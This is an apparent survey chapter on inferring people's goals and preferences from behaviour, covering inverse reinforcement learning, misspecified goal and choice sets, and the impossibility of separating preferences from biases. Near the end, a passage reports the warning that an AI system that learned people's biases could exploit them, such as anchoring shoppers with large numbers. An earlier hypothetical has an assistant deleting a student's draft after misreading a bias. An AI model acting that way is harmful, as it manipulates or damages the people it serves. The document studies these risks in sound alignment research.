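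Çelikok and colleagues describe a person who wants to eat healthily and asks a self-driving car to take them to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where the person would take over the controls and stop. A car that predicts this can avoid the shop by choosing a route two steps longer. The person can still overrule the car, but from further away the doughnuts may not seem worth the effort.

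## Goals, options and signals that the model leaves out

An observer who allows for false beliefs, short planning and temptation can still be wrong about a person whose goal isn't on the observer's list. The probabilities of the listed goals won't show that one is missing, because Bayes' rule rescales them to add up to one whatever the person does. They depend only on the ratios between the likelihoods, not on how small the likelihoods are. Suppose two listed goals start out equally probable, and the person's behaviour has a chance of one in a million under the first and one in a hundred million under the second. The first goal ends up with a probability of 99%, although neither explains the behaviour.

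### A trip to the printer

Suppose a printer is two steps to the right of the junction, but the observer considers only the kitchen and the exit. The person walks to the printer, picks up a page and walks back to the junction. At β = 0.5, those four steps have a probability of 0.047 for someone heading for the exit and 0.012 for someone heading for the kitchen. An observer who started with even odds is 80% confident that the person is leaving, even though the person has just walked away from the exit. After five such trips, the observer is 99.9% confident.

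Changing β can't add the printer to the list of possible goals, but the best-fitting value can show that something is missing. The trip is most probable at a β of about 0.15 if the goal is the exit, and at a β of zero if it is the kitchen. If the same person's walks normally fit a β of 0.5, either they have suddenly become careless or they want something else. Using the fitted values also prevents most of the false confidence. The two goals then explain the trip almost equally well, so five trips raise the probability of the exit only to about 59%.

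*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this warning sign in a robot arm, much as the drone described earlier used β to judge its own predictions. The arm learns from people how to carry a cup from a shelf to a table. Its model includes three features they might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. The arm keeps a probability for each combination of β and feature weights. The researchers fix the overall size of the weights, because larger weights could otherwise cancel out a smaller β.

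The robot inferred the right weights and the highest β from a perfect simulated demonstration of staying close to the table. It inferred the right weights and a somewhat lower β from a real person's slightly clumsy demonstration. Another perfect simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the robot's three features. The robot assigned almost equal probability to all the weights, at the lowest values of β. A robot could then stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the demonstration.

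People can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves, which leaves no time for the full calculation. The robot instead compares the push *u* with the gentlest push *u*\* that would have changed the features in the same way:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the model assumes people mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so the two pushes are similar and the estimate of β is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may also lower it slightly by accident, but that is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so the estimate is low.

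In one example, the robot's model included only the distance to the table, but the person kept correcting the robot so that it would hold the cup upright. With a fixed β, the robot treated these corrections as information about the table, and its path began to oscillate. When it estimated β instead, it largely ignored the corrections. It still couldn't learn that the cup should be upright, but it drew far fewer false conclusions.

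The warning appears only if pursuing the missing goal looks inefficient. If the printer were next to the exit, walking to it would look like a sensible way to leave, and β would stay high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often when the robot considers a richer set of objectives, because almost any single action will roughly fit one of them. The robot then needs much more, and more varied, input to rule out every objective on its list.

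### Coming up with new goals

A low β can show that the list is incomplete, but not what to add. People often think of new explanations as they watch, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* models how they might do this. In its experiment, 100 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and typed in any English words they thought it might be spelling. The blocks in each scene could spell between 145 and 807 words, so comparing a plan for every word would take a lot of work. The model avoids this by repeating three steps:

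1. It looks at the letters the agent has just stacked and uses statistics about English spelling to propose a few words.
2. It works out how well each word explains all the actions so far, and corrects for how readily the spelling statistics suggest that word.
3. It usually drops words that fit badly, then waits for the next action.

For example, an agent puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", which suggests "pink". It then puts "t" on top of "p". The spelling statistics still suggest "pink", but an agent that wanted to spell it would not have covered "p".

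The researchers measured the overlap between the model's guesses and people's on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.35 when the model proposed only two words at a time, 0.31 when it compared every possible word, and 0.30 to 0.32 for spelling statistics alone. The overlap between two halves of the human group was 0.44. These differences are small. Better evidence that people check their guesses against the agent's plan comes from scenes in which the obvious word made no sense, where people were considerably more accurate than the spelling statistics.

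The model can propose hundreds of goals, but each one is a word to spell. If the agent just wanted to build a tall tower, the model would still propose only words.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a description of a scene into a small program. The program defines the objects, the rules and the possible actions, as well as the goals, beliefs and costs that the agent might have. The system then converts a video of the agent into a series of states and actions, and a separate program performs Bayesian inverse planning. If the description includes the rule that one key opens every door of the same colour, the model of the scene changes without a programmer having to rewrite it.

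They tested the system on the food trucks, the gem mazes and several new versions of the mazes with different rules. Its answers matched people's judgements better than direct answers from language models, including GPT-4o and o3. Those models are now old, and current ones might do better. But the match was also significantly worse when the same language model wrote the program and then guessed the answer without the Bayesian calculation, so the explicit inference did contribute.

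The descriptions in these tests explained what the agents were trying to do, so the results don't show whether the system would include a goal that nobody had mentioned. If the language model leaves the printer out of its program, the Bayesian calculation will produce the same error as before.

### Options the person never had

An observer with the right list of goals can still misread a choice by being wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. An observer who assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

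The assumed options matter because the denominator of the softmax rule sums the weights of everything the person could have chosen. If the shopper saw only one packet and had to buy one, they would buy it with probability 1 whatever their preferences, so the purchase is no evidence of what they want. If the observer wrongly assumes that the shopper also saw the second packet, the observer will take the purchase as evidence for the opposite of what the shopper wants. Lowering β weakens this conclusion but never reverses it.

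Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by how the observer's list differs from the person's real options, and by whether the best option across both lists was one the person really had. They simulated people demonstrating routes across a grid containing lava, and robots inferring a reward from each demonstration. "Regret" is how much true reward a robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. Negative regret means the error happened to help.

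| Class | The observer's list | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because an observer whose only error is omitting options can't have listed a better one that the person lacked. The researchers also left out cases in which the person chose an option missing from the observer's list, since the observer would notice the error immediately.

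The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't affect the robot's plan enough to matter. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. The averages for A1 and A2 cancel out because the person makes the same choice in both classes, so swapping the two lists turns one kind of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret.

B3 does the most harm because the person's choice can be the worst option on the observer's list. Suppose a walker knows only two routes to the station, a 20-minute one with two busy crossings and a 25-minute one with three. They take the first. The observer doesn't know about the 25-minute route and assumes they could also have taken a quiet 10-minute route or a 15-minute route with one crossing. The walker chose the longest route on this list, with the most crossings, so they seem to like long walks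 and busy crossings. If the list also included the 25-minute route, the observer would at least see that the walker had avoided something worse.

For this reason, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend the reverse in *I Know What You Meant*. They prove that underestimating a person's options gives better worst-case performance than overestimating them, and argue that robots should take into account what people are unable to demonstrate.

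These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Jonnavittula and Losey start with the person's own demonstrations, then add simpler movements and similar ones that small changes to the controls would have produced. The person could probably have made all of these movements, so the list omits some of their options but includes few impossible ones. Freedman and colleagues found that such omissions did little harm on average. A list is dangerous when it omits bad options the person had and adds good ones they lacked. However, Freedman and colleagues mostly generated their lists at random, so their averages don't show how often real observers make each kind of error.

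### Actions meant to be understood

People also act differently when they want an observer to learn something. Suppose a walker is showing a new navigation app which roads they dislike. They might take a 6-minute detour around a busy crossing, although they would normally refuse a detour that long. If the app assumes the walker is just taking the route they prefer, it will infer that avoiding the crossing is worth at least 6 minutes to them. Modelling the walker's choices as noisy would make the app less certain of this, but would not account for the walker's intention to teach it.

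Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which models the interaction between a person and a robot as a game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what each of them does, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot needs to learn this function to help, and the person benefits from making it easier to learn. In standard IRL, by contrast, the person acts as if the robot already knew what they wanted.

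Two perfectly rational players who could agree on a strategy beforehand would have an optimal solution, but people can't usually do this. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, therefore assume that the person follows a softmax rule:

$$P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

The person's action is *a*<sub>H</sub>, the robot's is *a*<sub>R</sub>, and *b* is the robot's current belief about the person's goal θ. The action value *Q* depends on *b*, so an action can be worthwhile only because it corrects a false belief. The same formula serves as the robot's likelihood.

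This makes the problem circular, because the meaning of an action depends on who would take it, which in turn depends on how the robot will interpret it. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task to look for behaviour and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

In their example, a person wants to make soup, but the robot initially believes that they want salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to infer from their actions that they want soup. A "pragmatic" robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make this clear, so it switches to soup. Given the same actions from the person, only the pragmatic robot completes the meal.

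The researchers also calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes.

| The person's rationality | Standard IRL | Person who teaches, robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large unless the person is very erratic, but no real people took part. In the second column, both the person and the robot change: the person teaches, and the robot interprets the person's actions as teaching. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't trying to teach it. If the person waits because they are answering the phone, the pragmatic robot may still interpret the wait as a request for soup.

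The model also assumes that the person can tell what the robot believes, and that both give the same meaning to each signal. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red button and a blue button for requesting a red or a blue object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the reverse would work just as well if both sides expected it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but the mathematics alone gives no reason to choose it over the other.

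### People who are still learning

Standard IRL also assumes that the person's policy stays the same while the observer watches. Someone may not know whether they like jazz until they have heard some, and someone using a robot for the first time is still learning how it works. Their early choices don't reliably show what they want, but how those choices change can help reveal it. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped.

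Suppose the actions are buttons on a machine that dispenses two kinds of fruit. A person values the fruit they like at 2 and the other at −2, and chooses by the softmax rule with β = 0.5. If the machine swaps the fruit 40% of the time and the person knows this, they have little reason to prefer either button. They press the better one only 60% of the time, so each press is weak evidence of their preference. If the machine swaps the fruit half the time, their presses are no evidence of their preference.

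Suppose the person knows nothing about the machine, presses a button at random and gets a banana. If they judge the button only by this result, someone who likes bananas will press it again with probability 0.73, and someone who doesn't will do so with probability 0.27. The second press is therefore useful evidence however unreliable the machine is, provided the observer sees which fruit came out and knows that the person is learning.

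Giles and Chan found the same effect in simulations. In one task, they chose four reward functions that led to identical behaviour in anyone who already knew the task, so no amount of watching such a person would show which function was correct. When the simulated person learned by trial and error with β = 5, the observer became certain of the correct function. In a small grid world, a learner revealed more than a steady softmax agent at β = 2, but less at β = 10, when the steady agent made few mistakes.

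An observer who ignores learning loses this advantage and infers the reward function poorly. The grid world had 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4%. After 181 walks by a learner, an observer who assumed a steady policy had barely raised the probability of the correct reward function above 4%. An observer who treated a steady agent as a learner did about as badly.

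In most cases, an observer who knew that the agent was learning but had one setting of the learning rule wrong still did much better than one who ignored learning. The simulated learners all followed simple rules, so it is unclear how well an observer could model the way real people learn. Researchers often let people practise before they start recording, which makes the standard assumption more accurate but discards a period when people's changes of mind might have been informative.

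### Robots that create revealing moments

A passive observer may have to wait a long time for a choice that reveals the person's goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that tries to bring such choices about sooner. It also allows for different ways of pursuing the same goal. If the robot knows *n* policies that lead to goal *g*, the likelihood of an action is their average:

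$$\bar{\pi}_g(a \mid s, H) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_g^i(a \mid s, H)$$

where *H* is the history of earlier actions. Suppose half of the people heading for the kitchen prefer the longer way because it passes a window. With β = 0.5, someone heading for the kitchen is then equally likely to turn left or right. A right turn leaves a 36% chance that the person wants the kitchen, instead of 12%. The weights in the average stay equal, however, so the robot doesn't learn which way a particular person prefers.

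The robot looks a few moves ahead before it acts. It favours actions that are useful for many goals and that lead to states where people with different goals would do different things. In one test, a person and a robot prepare one of 30 meals together, taking turns, and only the person knows which one. If the robot can't tell whether the person is making oatmeal or a parfait, it fetches a spoon, which both require. The person then has to fetch either salt or sugar, which reveals the meal.

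In simulations, the meals took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a wrong move. The robot's method added 0.7 steps. A robot that chose actions mainly to change its own beliefs as much as possible added 7.0, and one that updated its beliefs without steering the person added 11.0. A version that considered only the current state and ignored earlier actions added 9.5.

The same approach worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person has a reason to conceal their plan. The seeker shows itself so that the hider flees towards a point where the routes to different hiding places split. The seeker then moves out of sight and watches which route the hider takes. In trials with real robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 steps longer, and chasing the hider took 24 longer.

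In all these tests, the robot had a complete list of goals and a ready-made set of policies for each one. The people were either simulated or played by one of the researchers. The method also assumes that people never make mistakes or change their goals. This is especially a problem for a robot that relies on a few decisive moments, because someone who accidentally reaches for the salt at one of them could badly mislead it.

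## Whether preferences can be told apart from biases

A robot that sees someone reach for the salt has to assume something about how often people reach for the wrong thing. Every method so far has relied on an assumption of this kind, whether about β, memory, attention or temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behavioural data is enough on its own to infer both what people want and how they go wrong.

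### One walk, many explanations

The argument starts by separating an agent's reward function *R* from its planner *p*. The planner includes the agent's biases and turns *R* into a policy, so that π = p(R).

The next step in the argument is to assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. No real observer could know this much, and watching for longer would add nothing. The observer only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

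Any reward function is compatible with a person's policy π if it is paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward. With such a planner, wanting to reach the kitchen, wanting to avoid the kitchen and wanting to be on the moon all lead to the same walk. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore does not, by itself, rule out any reward function.

Suppose the person at the junction always turns left and walks to the kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann's three "degenerate" explanations would describe this person as follows.

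| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | They want nothing, and walk to the kitchen anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | They enjoy each step of this exact walk and don't care where it leads |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | They dislike every step they take, and take it for that reason |

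All three predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but they have different implications for an assistant. If the person wants nothing, the assistant has no reason to help. If the person enjoys whatever they do, they never make a mistake, so the assistant has nothing to correct. If they dislike whatever they do, the assistant should try to stop them.

Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also fits if both the reward and the planner are reversed. For example, a person who wants a short walk and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants a long walk and plans as badly as possible.

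Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be. Calling part of the person's behaviour a mistake requires a standard for what they should have done, and the facts about what they did do not imply one.

### Why watching in more buildings does not help

Ordinary ambiguity about rewards, such as potential-based shaping, is less serious because the observer knows the planner. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides this ambiguity into a harmless part, such as the scale of the reward, and a part that comes from observing the person in too few environments. An observer who can choose the environments can remove the second part, and the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required.

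Similar results hold for people who follow the soft model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that their behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to a potential. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that watching two people with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can reduce the remaining ambiguity to a constant. But the latter paper acknowledges that real people do not follow this idealised model.

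If the planner is unknown, observing a person in more environments no longer helps to identify their preferences. An observer who follows the person through twenty buildings has more actions to explain, but the indifferent planner produces all of those actions whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann construct their explanations from the complete policy, which already covers every building, so observing the person in another one cannot rule those explanations out.

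### How much an assistant could lose

An assistant that doesn't know the reward function might still look for a policy that is reasonably good whatever the person wants. There is a limit to how well this can work. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest total reward that any policy could earn under *R*, and let *v* be what the assistant's policy earns. The assistant's regret, the reward it fails to earn, is *M* − *v*. Under the opposite reward function, −*R*, the best possible total is −*m* and the assistant earns −*v*, so its regret is *v* − *m*. Adding the two gives

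$$(M - v) + (v - m) = M - m$$

The sum doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so at least one of the two regrets is half or more of *M* − *m*, the regret of the worst possible policy.

Suppose an assistant steers a wheelchair to the kitchen and can use only the two direct routes, with values of −3 (left) and −7 (right). If it always goes left, its regret is 0 if the person wants a short ride and 4 if they want a long one. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 2 in both cases. No strategy brings both figures below 2.

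This theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which concerns agents that receive a false reward signal. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought applying the theorem to preferences had taken little work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example that doesn't need opposite rewards. If the person wants to be in one of two places and the assistant doesn't know which, no strategy has a better worst case than alternating between them, which loses half the attainable reward.

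These are worst cases, and an assistant could reasonably ignore the possibility that someone wants the longest ride to the kitchen. But it needs a basis for doing so, which the person's behaviour doesn't provide. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, since scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data.

### Whether simplicity can settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a planner and reward fitting the policy can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more instructions then turn the policy into one of the degenerate explanations. The degenerate explanations are therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

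Suppose the shortest explanation takes 1,000,000 bits, and the extra instructions for a degenerate one add at most 100. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit. If the sensible explanation takes 1,001,000 bits, the degenerate one is at least 2<sup>900</sup> times as probable. But if the sensible explanation is the shortest, it could be up to 2<sup>100</sup> times as probable as the degenerate one. The second half of the argument must therefore show that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest.

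Armstrong and Mindermann offer this half as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation has to contain a huge amount of detail about people's biases. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour without finding one.

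The same NIPS reviewer thought an earlier version of this step relied on a strong, unjustified assumption, but found the later explanation convincing. Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about people but included no experiments on them.

Defenders of Occam's razor can fairly reply that the arguments for the conjecture show only that the sensible explanation is complicated, while the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the alternatives. If people's behaviour comes from wants and biases, the shortest program for that behaviour may well contain them. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would consist of that same program plus some extra code.

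The reply also compares the problem to physics. A physicist could "explain" the universe with an initial state that lists everything that will ever happen and laws that do nothing. The correct laws are complicated, and physicists are still working them out, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

Two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions and still require an assistant to do opposite things, so it matters which one is true. By contrast, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that if two theories of gravity make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which of them is true.

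The reply also doesn't address the mirror image of the sensible explanation. The sensible explanation of the walk to the kitchen combines a reward of −1 per step with a planner that seeks the highest total. The mirror image combines a reward of +1 per step with a planner that seeks the lowest total, and it takes no more code to write. Simplicity might therefore rule out the three degenerate explanations and still leave the observer unable to tell whether the person likes or dislikes walking.

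Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore does not prove that simplicity cannot separate preferences from biases, but the reply gives little reason to expect that it can. It could do so only if the brain contained something like a planner and a reward function as separate parts. If the brain works in some other way, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain neither.

### Changing the measure of simplicity

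The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation is extremely long. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable one. This leaves a gap in the argument, but an observer can make little use of it because designing such a language would require already knowing the sensible explanation.

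Other measures don't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length would not rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not a combination of two, such as treating the person as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

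### Six ways to bid for chocolate

Armstrong gives a more lifelike example in *toy model of preference bias and extra information*. A person bids for a bar of chocolate in an auction designed so that the best strategy is to bid what the bar is worth to them. They value their favourite kind at €40 and the other at €30. The auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0 at random before describing the bar. Hearing 60 raises the bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour".

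Suppose the person bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60, €30 for it after hearing 0, and €10 less for dark chocolate in each case. Several explanations fit these bids. The most obvious is that they prefer milk chocolate and are subject to anchoring. They might instead have no bias and enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard. Or they might prefer dark chocolate but have a second bias that adds €10 to anything described as "sweet" and takes €10 off anything described as "sour". It is also possible that these descriptions actually change how much they enjoy the chocolate.

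Combining these possibilities gives six explanations for the same bids, and choosing between them takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids don't contain. The explanations also lead to different advice. For example, someone who prefers dark chocolate but dislikes the word "sour" might be grateful for a different label.

More experiments may not be enough to tell a preference from a bias. If the person could choose the number that the auctioneer mentions, someone who enjoys matching it should pick 0, because they would then enjoy naming a low price. Someone who knows about their anchoring bias might instead choose the price they already intended to bid. An observer who sees this second choice could still call the person fully rational by adding a reward for choosing such numbers.

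That extra reward looks contrived only to someone who already assumes that people generally want to keep their money and may try to correct biases they know about. These assumptions are true of most people, but the experimenter did not infer them from the bids.

### Christiano's easy problem

Christiano had described the same difficulty in 2015, without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought there had been very little progress on the general problem, and that it would be hard to solve even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy world.

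The table already predicts everything the person does, so the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, can't show which actions to treat as errors. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than writing a complete model of how they behave.

The question of what the brain is optimising may not have a good answer. Evolution produced a mixture of interacting processes, and Christiano suspects that the most principled answer would be something like "reproductive success", which is not what most people mean by what they want. Cognitive science might show that the question was badly defined.

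Christiano's worry is more basic than Armstrong and Mindermann's. They show that an observer cannot find the right combination of planner and reward from behaviour, whereas Christiano allows that there may be no right combination.

### The assumptions people share

People seem to tell preferences from biases every day. If a colleague walks into a glass door, nobody concludes that the colleague meant to hit it. In the experiments with aliens and food trucks, people who saw the same movements mostly agreed about what the agent wanted.

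The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these "normative assumptions", because they concern which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares dividing someone into preferences and rationality to taking Dennett's intentional stance. It is a way of looking at a person, and people do it without noticing.

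An engineer could therefore try to build people's own assumptions into the observer. But people agree much more about glass doors than about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values. For difficult choices, somebody has to decide whose assumptions the observer will use, and when.

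### Learning the planner with a neural network

The theorem rules out learning with no assumptions, but it doesn't establish how well an observer could do with a few weak ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this by training a neural network to act as the planner, which takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the researchers could also infer the reward by adjusting it until the network's policy matched the person's.

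They assumed throughout that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because the mirror image also plans in the same way everywhere. They therefore tried two additional assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network first learned to plan like the person from 7,000 mazes with known rewards. The researchers then fixed the network and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other mazes.
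- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner in simulated mazes. The researchers then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour.

The experiments used twelve simulated agents in place of people. Six chose without noise: a perfect planner, a short-sighted one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated this. The other six were the same agents with softmax noise added to their choices. The researchers scored each method by planning perfectly for the reward it inferred and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

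| How the observer modelled the planner | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choices | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes softmax choices | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts close to optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| The same network without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
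| Exact planning algorithm that assumes no bias | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a network that only approximates planning. For the perfect planner, the exact algorithm earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards.

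The results with and without noise partly support this conclusion. The exact algorithm beat both learned planners for all six agents without noise, even though it ignored the biases that five of the agents had. Shah and colleagues suggest that ignoring biases can do little harm in these mazes because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, however odd its route. With noisy agents, the exact algorithm did far worse than either learned planner, so a good model of noise mattered more here than exact planning.

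The results without a near-optimal start illustrate Armstrong and Mindermann's point. Shah and colleagues tested how well each method predicted an agent's moves after they had rearranged the walls. When the agent was a perfect planner, the network without a near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of moves, the network with one predicted 63.6%, and the exact algorithm predicted 25.7%. (Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all the scores.) The methods ranked in the reverse order at inferring rewards, so choosing the one that best predicted behaviour would have meant choosing the one whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

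These experiments used small mazes, simulated agents and thousands of examples. The network's design dates from 2016, and a better one would lose less accuracy, but the method would still need the two assumptions. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what psychologists know about biases.

### What restores the distinction, and what it costs

The most direct way to tell preferences from biases is to observe people doing tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did in their Lunar Lander study. But the researcher is still assuming that the person wants the specified reward. A participant asked to land a spacecraft may mostly want the session to end. Shah and colleagues also think that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so what the observer learns from one task may not apply to others.

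Assuming that people are close to optimal requires no special tasks, and it rules out the explanation that they have the opposite preferences and consistently act against them. However, the assumption is least reliable for people who are far from optimal, and they would benefit most from an assistant.

An observer who considers only a short list of possible biases, such as Evans and colleagues' hyperbolic discounting, can infer the bias and the reward together. If the list is right, biased behaviour can give the observer information about the reward that rational behaviour would not. *Human irrationality* gives an example in which two rewards lie close to a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, while an overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

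If the list of possible biases is wrong, the observer may mistake one bias for another. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late after several sleepless nights. The student underestimated the work. An observer who considers only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so the student can write it again.

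The observer can also ask people what they want. This would quickly settle whether someone enjoys walking, for example, but only if the observer assumes that they are sincere and know their own preferences. Speech is part of the policy too, so the indifferent planner accounts for someone saying they want coffee in the same way as it accounts for them turning left.

Other methods change the conditions under which people give evidence. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks for extra demonstrations in which people pay attention to particular features. Someone who carries a mug over a laptop may not mind the risk, or may not have thought about the laptop. The method gives each feature its own rationality parameter. In the extra demonstrations, this parameter is high for the features the robot asked about and low for the others. The reward function is the same in the original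 and extra demonstrations, so differences between them can separate indifference from inattention. However, the method has to assume that people can direct their attention as the robot asks.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) study whether people can learn to express their preferences in the way a model assumes. If they can, the model fits better without any change to its mathematics. But it may fit only people who have been taught to do this, and it doesn't explain how they choose at other times.

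Looking inside a person would provide evidence that is missing from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and the only hand that could beat it is a pair of tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet, so the better hand takes the money. Her call fits two explanations. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which suggest she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confidence, which suggests he will win.

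The two versions of Alice make the same choice for opposite reasons. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. Even then, the observer would have to trust that a variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability. A brain has no such labels, so the observer would first have to work out which activity represents a belief and which represents a desire.

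Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI system that did learn people's biases could use them to exploit people. An online shop that knows exactly how anchoring affects a customer could correct for it when recommending chocolate, or exploit it by mentioning a large number just before showing the price.

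## How much a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward

An observer can separate preferences from biases only by making assumptions about the person, and some of those assumptions will be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that nobody will ever have a completely accurate model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether small errors in the model cause small or large errors in the inferred reward function.

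### Good predictions, wrong values

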